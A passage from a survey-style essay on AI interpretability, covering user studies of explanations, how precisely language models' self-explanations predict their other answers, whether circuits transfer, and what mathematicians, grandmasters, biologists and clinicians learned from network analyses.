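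In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the program was wrong in a third of the practice situations. Both kinds of explanation seemed to make people follow its advice more often, even when it was wrong, and neither helped them make correct decisions more often.

People often generalise unprompted from explanations of single outputs. Buijsman cites a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people read several SHAP explanations of single outputs, inferred from them how the system behaved in general, and were typically wrong. The two-input network described at the start shows how this can happen even if every explanation is correct. If its four possible input pairs are equally common, its average output is 0.5. For (1,0), the output is 1, and SHAP splits the 0.5 difference from the average equally between the two inputs, so x1 gets +0.25. For (1,1), x1 is still on, but the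 output is 0 and x1 gets −0.25. A reader who saw only the first explanation would naturally conclude that switching x1 on raises the output.

But explanations can help people predict a system. Buijsman also cites experiments by Brian Lim and colleagues in which people who had read the rules behind a system's outputs predicted its behaviour most accurately. In 2023, Greta Warren and colleagues tested explanations of a program that estimated whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read causes ("because he drank many units") and others read counterfactuals ("if he had drunk fewer units"), and both kinds improved their predictions. Most adults already know that more drinks mean more alcohol in the blood, so the participants probably supplied the right generalisation themselves. They were more satisfied with the counterfactuals but predicted no better with them, which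 suggests that readers' satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an explanation applies to other inputs.

### Language models explaining their own answers

When a language model explains an answer, it often gives a general statement that a reader can apply to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured how well such statements predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation led the reader to predict the model wrongly, even though "no" is the correct answer.

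Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human judges then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers discarded questions for which it implied nothing. Each explanation got two scores, based on the questions that remained:

generality = 1 − average of α(q, r) over all pairs of questions q and r

precision = share of the questions to which the model gives the answer that the reader expects

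Here α measures how similar two questions are. One version divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "can" and "a". For example, "all birds can fly" could have three follow-up questions: "Can penguins fly?", "Can ostriches fly?" and "Can a sparrow cross a river?" The first two share one word out of three, and the other pairs share none. The average similarity is 1/9, and the generality is 0.89. If the model answers "no", "no" and "yes", the precision is 1/3.

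Unlike coverage, generality in this sense measures how varied the questions are. Precision is fidelity as it reaches a human reader.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. On yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's of 81 to 84%. There was no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written afterwards. To check the method, the researchers also made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision dropped from 83% to 38%, which shows that the measure can detect bad explanations.

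The precision of about 80% is only slightly higher than the models' accuracy on the original questions, which was 76%. If the follow-up questions were about equally hard, a reader who knew the right answers could have ignored the explanations and predicted the models' answers almost as well. The explanations seem to have been more informative on a second task, in which the models picked the reply to an online post that people preferred. The models were right 67% of the time on that task and precision was 89%, but GPT-4 made the predictions instead of a human reader.

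Some of the errors may come from what readers know rather than from the explanations. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation for an answer is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model has not learned that pigs are omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure, because a reader cannot check what a model has learned before every question.

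Their most important finding is that an explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logical it seems to people, had practically no connection with its precision. Across different explanations of the same answer, the correlation was about 0.01 or 0.02. Careless ratings cannot be the whole reason, because human judges' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at nearly 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them any more reliable as guides to the model. Generality had no connection with precision either. Broader explanations did not fail more often, whereas broader rules for the six-out-of-ten classifier do.

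Yes/no questions are a convenient test because a reader can name the exact answer to expect. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, by Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), therefore breaks each explanation into separate points and counts how many of them turn up in the model's output for a new input:

precision = (points of the explanation that appear in the new output) / (all points of the explanation)

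An input counts only if it contains everything the explanation gives as a reason. When people were the judges, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for its news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for its medical advice, where they were also much less general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 showed the same contrast when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

This contrast probably exaggerates how well models explain their summaries. Limpijankit and colleagues told the models to explain summaries in abstract terms, such as "include the key event", which nearly every decent summary of any article does. A reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The medical figures probably understate how well models explain their advice. In one of the paper's examples, a user reports chest pain during exercise, and the model suggests exercising less intensely. If the user adds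 that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may suggest stopping it instead. The second answer does not follow from the explanation of the first, but a sensible adviser should change the advice given the new information. The medical measurements were also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, against 96% for news.

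Limpijankit and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models were unable to follow their own explanations. When the prompt for the new input included the original explanation, precision rose to 1.00. Without it, the models usually followed their explanations only in part.

### Circuits on new inputs

Explanations based on a network's internals, rather than on what it writes about itself, can also fail on new inputs. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on artificial tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified them by compressing their activations or replacing groups of similar ones with a single value. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data, but matched them less well on inputs with unfamiliar structure, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes the original succeeded where the simplified version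 failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. Even when it did better, the simplified version failed as an explanation, because someone who studied it would have expected the original to do as well.

Researchers who look for circuits usually collect many examples of a task, score every connection in the network by how much it matters on average, and keep the highest-scoring ones. This gives one circuit for the whole task, which seems more general than a graph for one prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether it really is. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a separate circuit for each variant, and tried it on the others. They scored circuits by

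(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. For m(circuit), everything outside the circuit keeps the activations it had for a different prompt, and for m(nothing) the whole network does. Suppose the intact network prefers the right answer by 4, the circuit alone by 3, and with no circuit the preference is −1. The score is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

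One of the tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Another is to recall which object is in which box. The remaining two are addition and continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance variation could explain. In three language models, with 136 pairs of variants, the results were:

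| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each of the 136 pairs allows two attempts at transfer, and 172 of the 272 attempts succeeded. This total depends heavily on the box task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. The most striking failure also comes from the box task. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object, although most readers would consider these the same task.

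In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not work for adding three. The three-number circuit may contain the two-number one, which would explain why transfer worked in only one direction. A researcher who wants an explanation that applies to more inputs might therefore start with the harder version of a task.

The repeated-sequence tasks in the last row are contrary evidence. All nine pairs transferred in both directions, in all three models. The circuits that continue repeated sequences are among the best known in language models, and the general descriptions people give of them seem justified.

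An explanation of one output may not carry to an input that differs only in wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt in two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Prompts from the same template, a fixed sentence with slots for different words, mostly had similar circuits. But when GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. In one case, a circuit that should have made plural verbs more likely made singular verbs more likely when the researchers used it on a different sentence.

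Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. But their own results suggest that these phrasings could still share a small number of circuits, since many templates fall into two groups. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell in advance which circuit a new phrasing will use.

Wu and colleagues also tested the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built to be readable, using tasks that included closing a string with the right quotation mark. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for entirely different tasks, by a similar amount. Wu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the sparser models used one method for all templates or the same few parts for several methods.

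Overlap is hard to interpret in larger models as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) say a circuit should be consistent, with the same parts recurring across examples of a task, and specific, with different tasks having different circuits. They studied six tasks in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of parts that mattered most as the example's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task.

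The overlap between a typical example's circuit and the task's circuit depended on what counted as a part. About 89% of the example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit when the parts were attention heads and entire layers of units, but only about 4% did when the parts were single units. In a model with 234 of the larger components, an example's circuit has 23 parts, and about 20 of them would be shared. In a model with 230,000 units, it has 23,000 parts, and about 900 would be shared.

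Li and Subramani tested whether circuits were specific to a task by switching them off. With circuits of large components, switching off a task's own circuit lowered the model's accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit did. With circuits of single units, the difference was 29.4 points. So the large components recur reliably but explain little about any particular task. The single units are tied to one task but vary from one example to the next. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, behaved much like single units.

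Addition was an exception. Removing the components that belonged only to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy at addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks, so some large components are fairly specialised.

According to Li and Subramani, Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the name task and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their attention heads in common in GPT-2 Medium, and concluded that the model was reusing a method. Li and Subramani point out that shared parts could also be ones that every task needs. All six of their own tasks shared 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole layers of units and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, so the shared components do not look like a method for any particular task. However, Merullo's two tasks both involve picking an item out of the text,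 so they are more likely to share a method than, for example, Li and Subramani's addition and school science quiz tasks.

### Where generality is lost

The user studies show that people can misjudge how an explanation applies to other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues' students predicted the same kinds of model whichever explanation they read, so the model cannot explain why one LIME explanation led to 28 wrong predictions and one anchor led to none. The anchor stated conditions that showed the students when to stop applying it. The insulin program was too simple for its complexity to have been the obstacle. Making networks more readable would not solve either problem, but stating where an explanation applies, or giving readers the whole set of rules at once, might.

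The self-explanations are harder to diagnose because the model produces both the explanation and the behaviour. When the two don't match, the explanation may never have described how the model reached its answer, or it may have done so but the model reaches its other answers differently. Precision scores only compare outputs, so telling these possibilities apart would require looking inside the model.

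Circuits come closest to showing that the network itself can cause an explanation to fail on other inputs, because researchers can test a circuit by running it instead of guessing what it implies. Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain several mechanisms without its score revealing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found using only additions scored 0.92 on additions and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit found using an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes, so it looked like a general explanation. But it was largely two explanations combined, since 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both.

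For the six-out-of-ten classifier, the word "count" could replace a long list of narrow rules. But if a network uses separate mechanisms for different phrasings of a task, no single word can describe them all, and an accurate explanation of how it does the task has to describe each one. A short explanation of one output would then be narrow because of how the network works, even with a good method and a careful reader.

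How often this happens is uncertain, partly because different methods for finding circuits give different results. Li and Subramani compared two methods and found that, for the same task, their circuits of components had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave circuits for *different* tasks an overlap of 0.56, so some of the apparent variety could come from the method. Wu and colleagues used a better way of scoring connections and got more stable circuits when they drew new examples from the same template. The methods are unlikely to explain all of the variety, because the differences between templates remained and, in Rai and colleagues' failures of transfer, the circuits failed to reproduce the network's behaviour.

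Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples before looking for circuits, so that each group contains only examples the network handles the same way. Their program sorts examples by which connections matter for each, without using information about which variant each belongs to. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it put at least 87% of the examples into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with about 50% for random sorting. For pairs with some transfer, the circuits from its groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. So far, the program reliably separates mechanisms only when they have little in common.

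## What domain experts have learned from networks and their explanations

The tasks in most circuit studies, such as matching brackets or recalling which box holds an object, require no special knowledge. When a network plays chess or reads chest X-rays, a domain expert might recognise something in it that an engineer would miss. Researchers have tested this in several fields, and the experts who learned something nearly always worked from material that someone had first extracted from the network and put into another form.

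### Complete access to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that people already understand completely. It was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

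They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. The part of the chip that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

| Method | What it found | Why that fell short |
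|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that store a state | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups do not show how it computes |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 that only one of the games needed | These transistors belong to general parts such as adders |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | A few transistors that closely tracked brightness | The ones they examined had no direct role in setting it |
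| Predict one region's activity from another's | Registers influence the accumulator, where results collect | In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction |
| Summarise all activity as six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Neither reveals how the chip processes an instruction |

When Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, 1,560 of them each proved necessary for all three games to start, and about 45% made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary only for Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading and doubt that the result would carry over to other games.

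People who study neural networks use similar methods when they switch off units or look for the inputs that activate them. But engineers designed the 6502 in modules, so it certainly has a short description at several levels, while a trained network may not have one. The experiment therefore shows that trained scientists with perfect data can fail to find a readable description that exists, but it doesn't show that networks have such descriptions.

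Jonas and Kording also studied the chip only during the start of three games. They think disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and that a scientist who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Researchers studying a network can choose its task and look for a method they already have in mind. The useful knowledge here is about how machines compute, so skill at a game such as Donkey Kong would not have helped.

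### Addition on a circle

Almost every adult is an expert at addition, but few would recognise how some networks do it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. One well-studied case uses the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, so 112 + 3 wraps around to 2.

The network places each number on a circle. On the simplest circle, the number a sits at an angle of 360° · a/113, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network stores an angle α as the pair cos α and sin α, so it cannot just add angles. It combines the pairs with identities that students learn in trigonometry:

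cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which one can write as

score(c) = Σ cos(360° · k · (a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over several circles, and k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round each one. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. With only the simplest circle, k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, and a little noise could raise its score above the right answer's. On a circle with k = 30, the same wrong answer scores −0.10. Networks of this kind used between three and eight circles.

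A mathematician would understand these formulas at once, but the network's file contains only tables of weights. Nanda and colleagues found the circles using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Most of the waves were negligible, and the few large ones gave the values of k. They confirmed the method by removing particular waves from the network and observing the effect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises the result without trigonometry: the network represents numbers as rotations and combines the rotations.

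### Disagreement about the method

Researchers have given several competing explanations of how networks do even this small task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues review these and try to reconcile them in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The method described above is known as the Clock. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, which they called the Pizza, and that one network can contain both. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. If their angles are α and β, the midpoint lies in the direction (α + β)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. When the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to determine, and the network has to rely on other circles.

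McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more abstract method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This works because 91 is 7 · 13. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be factored this way, but a network can do something similar with groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle. Each circle narrows the answer down to one such group, and only the right answer belongs to all of the groups.

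They also derive how many circles are enough if the values of k are chosen at random. Their formula gives six circles for 113 numbers, and seven for 1,000, for a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of its own score. This fits the three to eight circles found earlier, and McCracken and colleagues saw the number of circles grow just as slowly in networks with one to four layers.

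Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same depends on what the reader wants to predict. The abstract method is enough to predict how many circles a larger network will use, but predicting the effect of changing one set of weights requires knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza. Both descriptions are much shorter than the weights, and people who knew group theory and neural networks needed about two years to get from the first to the second.

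The experts' success also depended on the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyse exactly, because mathematicians do not have an explicit method for all of them. Experts can recognise a network's method much more easily if their field already contains it.

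### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three language models trained on ordinary text. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for a number a fit a formula with nine terms:

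activations ≈ C · (a, cos(360° · a/T), sin(360° · a/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of fitted coefficients. The first term places the numbers along a line and each T adds a circle, so with a single circle the numbers would form a helix. A number's position on the T = 10 circle depends only on its last digit, and the T = 2 circle separates odd numbers from even ones.

The sum 36 + 59 shows why a network might use several circles. On the circle for T = 100, the two numbers have angles of 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95. If the network's result is off by up to 10°, the answer could be anything from 93 to 97. On the circle for T = 10, the angles are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. This is the same position as 180°, the angle for 5. An error of 10° does not matter there, because neighbouring digits are 36° apart. The answer must therefore be 95, the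 only number from 93 to 97 that ends in 5. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku based on attribution graphs is similar, with one path finding the last digit and others the rough size, although the two teams used different methods and models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix. They gave GPT-J a sum with its first number changed, replaced the activations at that number with those for the original number, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. The real activations raised it by 8.34, activations computed from the nine-term formula by 7.21, and activations from a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. So the formula captures most of what the model needs for addition. It works less well for multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations. A general-purpose summary of the same size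 did better than the helix on this task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt, middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's units were enough for it to complete 80% of the sums it was tested on. The researchers suspect that the middle layers use the trigonometric identities to combine the two helices into one, but they could not isolate this calculation. Without that step, their findings do not rule out what Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024, that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb and no single method.

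A mathematician can recognise what GPT-J represents before and after the crucial step, but not the step itself. Even this required searching for waves in GPT-J's activations for 361 numbers, fitting a formula and running a series of experiments. That work depended heavily on knowledge of Fourier analysis and hardly at all on knowing how to add.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess is a better test of subject knowledge, because strong players have a rich vocabulary for positions and plans. Some of this vocabulary matches what networks compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network's activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the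 Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers may still use these concepts in a form that the detectors missed, or may use others that players have no words for.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts of this second kind and tried to teach them to people. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to look ahead along many possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the best continuation, z⁺, with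 those along a worse one, z⁻. They represented a concept as an arrow v, like the arrows for features in a sparse autoencoder, and minimised

|v1| + |v2| + … + |vn|

subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move. The sum favours arrows with few non-zero entries. (An arrow of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working program also has to exclude that.) The resulting arrow points towards something that the better plan has more of. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

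Schut and colleagues first tested whether each arrow could be used to teach another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test ruled out 97.6% of the arrows as useless for teaching.

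Schut and colleagues next filtered the arrows for novelty. They tried to rebuild each arrow from patterns in the network's activations, once using patterns from AlphaZero's games and once using patterns from grandmasters' games. They kept an arrow only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining arrows. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

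Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They received no name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
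|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the king's defences, which makes it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later, although the detour seems pointless at first. The player who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. He called a related idea useful but "not natural".

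Schut and colleagues stress that their study was small. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error is too small to fit these results. Eight whole-number gains, two losses and three zeros that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average is then less than three standard errors above zero, not seven, which still suggests a real gain but is much weaker evidence.

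A larger problem is that no grandmaster practised on random positions, although some of the student networks did. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but think the second is less likely with players this strong, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

If the gains are real, the grandmasters learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves in new positions, so they understood something by Páez's standard, which looks at what people can do. But neither they nor the researchers could state it in general terms, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear what the examples of one concept have in common. The grandmasters also never saw a weight or an activation.

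### Features in biological models

Biologists have named many things but found few general laws. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, attribute the scarcity of laws to living systems having many parts, behaving differently as conditions change, and having properties that are hard to predict from their parts. A biologist is therefore unlikely to find the kind of neat formula that the mathematicians found in a network, but might recognise many of a network's features one by one.

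In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ESM-2, a network that learned to fill in missing pieces of protein sequences. They compared each feature the autoencoders found with Swiss-Prot, a database in which expert curators record what is known about each protein's parts. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched an entry well, covering up to 143 biological concepts, such as places where a protein binds another molecule. At most 46 of the network's own units in a layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

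The labels therefore came from curators who had never looked at the network. For other features, a language model wrote descriptions, and Simon and Zou tested how well these descriptions predicted each feature's activity on further proteins. Matching features to a database is quick and hard to manipulate, but it can only find concepts that biologists already have. A feature without a match could be a discovery or an artefact of the autoencoder, and telling which requires other evidence.

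Garyk Brixi and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to Evo 2, a network trained on DNA from across the tree of life. One of its features was active both on stretches of viral DNA within bacterial genomes and on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. A biologist can see that both come from viruses, but an engineer would probably have thought the two patterns were unrelated and called the feature polysemantic.

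Lawrence and colleagues discuss the philosopher Henk de Regt's standard for this kind of understanding. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A biologist who knows that a feature marks viral DNA can predict where else it will be active, but not what the network will output there, because the output depends on how thousands of features interact.

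### Explanations at the bedside

Clinicians need explanations that help them notice when a network is wrong, whereas a grandmaster can assume that AlphaZero's move is good and try to learn from it.

In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from an AI model, and half of them also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older.

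| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions did a lot of harm, and the heat maps did not reliably reduce it, since the difference of about two points could easily be chance. This was despite the heat maps for biased models marking areas that had little to do with the disease, which these clinicians had the training to notice. Highlighting the snow was enough to reveal the wolf classifier's flaw. A heat map on an X-ray also shows which areas influenced the prediction, but it does not show what the model detected there, and a busy clinician can usually think of a medical reason why an area would matter.

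Explaining a network's output in experts' own terms may not be enough to improve their decisions. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave 116 dermatologists a system for diagnosing melanoma that explained its predictions in the terms dermatologists use and marked the relevant parts of the skin. The predictions improved the dermatologists' diagnoses. Adding the explanations made them more confident and more trusting, but did not clearly improve their diagnoses further.

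People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the entire model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that was only a weighted sum of two or eight variables. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Those who saw a two-variable model and its weights were best at predicting what it would do. But seeing the weights did not help people make better use of the predictions, and it made them worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

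These participants were not domain experts, and a property agent might have spotted the odd apartment anyway. But the result shows that people can know exactly how a model gets its answer and still fail to ask whether the answer makes sense.

### What made the successes possible

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Every successful case fits this definition. Nanda and colleagues turned weights into waves, Simon and Zou turned activations into features and matched them to a database, and Schut and colleagues turned vectors into chess puzzles. Each of these translations required knowledge of networks. Subject knowledge became useful after the translation, or during it when the translators had that knowledge themselves and could guess what to look for.

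The translation also needs existing terms for what the network has learned. Mathematicians already had trigonometry and group theory, and biologists had decades of curated labels. The chess study is the exception, because its concepts had no names and it used examples instead. The examples were enough to improve the grandmasters' play, but the grandmasters could not say when a concept applies. Anchors were safer than LIME because they included that information.

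Asking a narrow question also helps. The mathematicians in Duede's knot example used their network only to find which geometric quantities mattered most. The three they got describe two lengths associated with the knot, each with a direction. The mathematicians had to work out for themselves how to combine these. They divided one by the other and took part of the result as a new quantity, which they named the natural slope. They needed their knowledge of knots to do this, and a proof could settle whether they were right.

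Clinicians had no precise question and no way to check the answer in the time they had. When they were given a heat map, they still had to work out what it meant, whether it showed a good reason for the diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis was right regardless. They could probably contribute more by helping engineers name a network's features beforehand than by judging its explanations one patient at a time.
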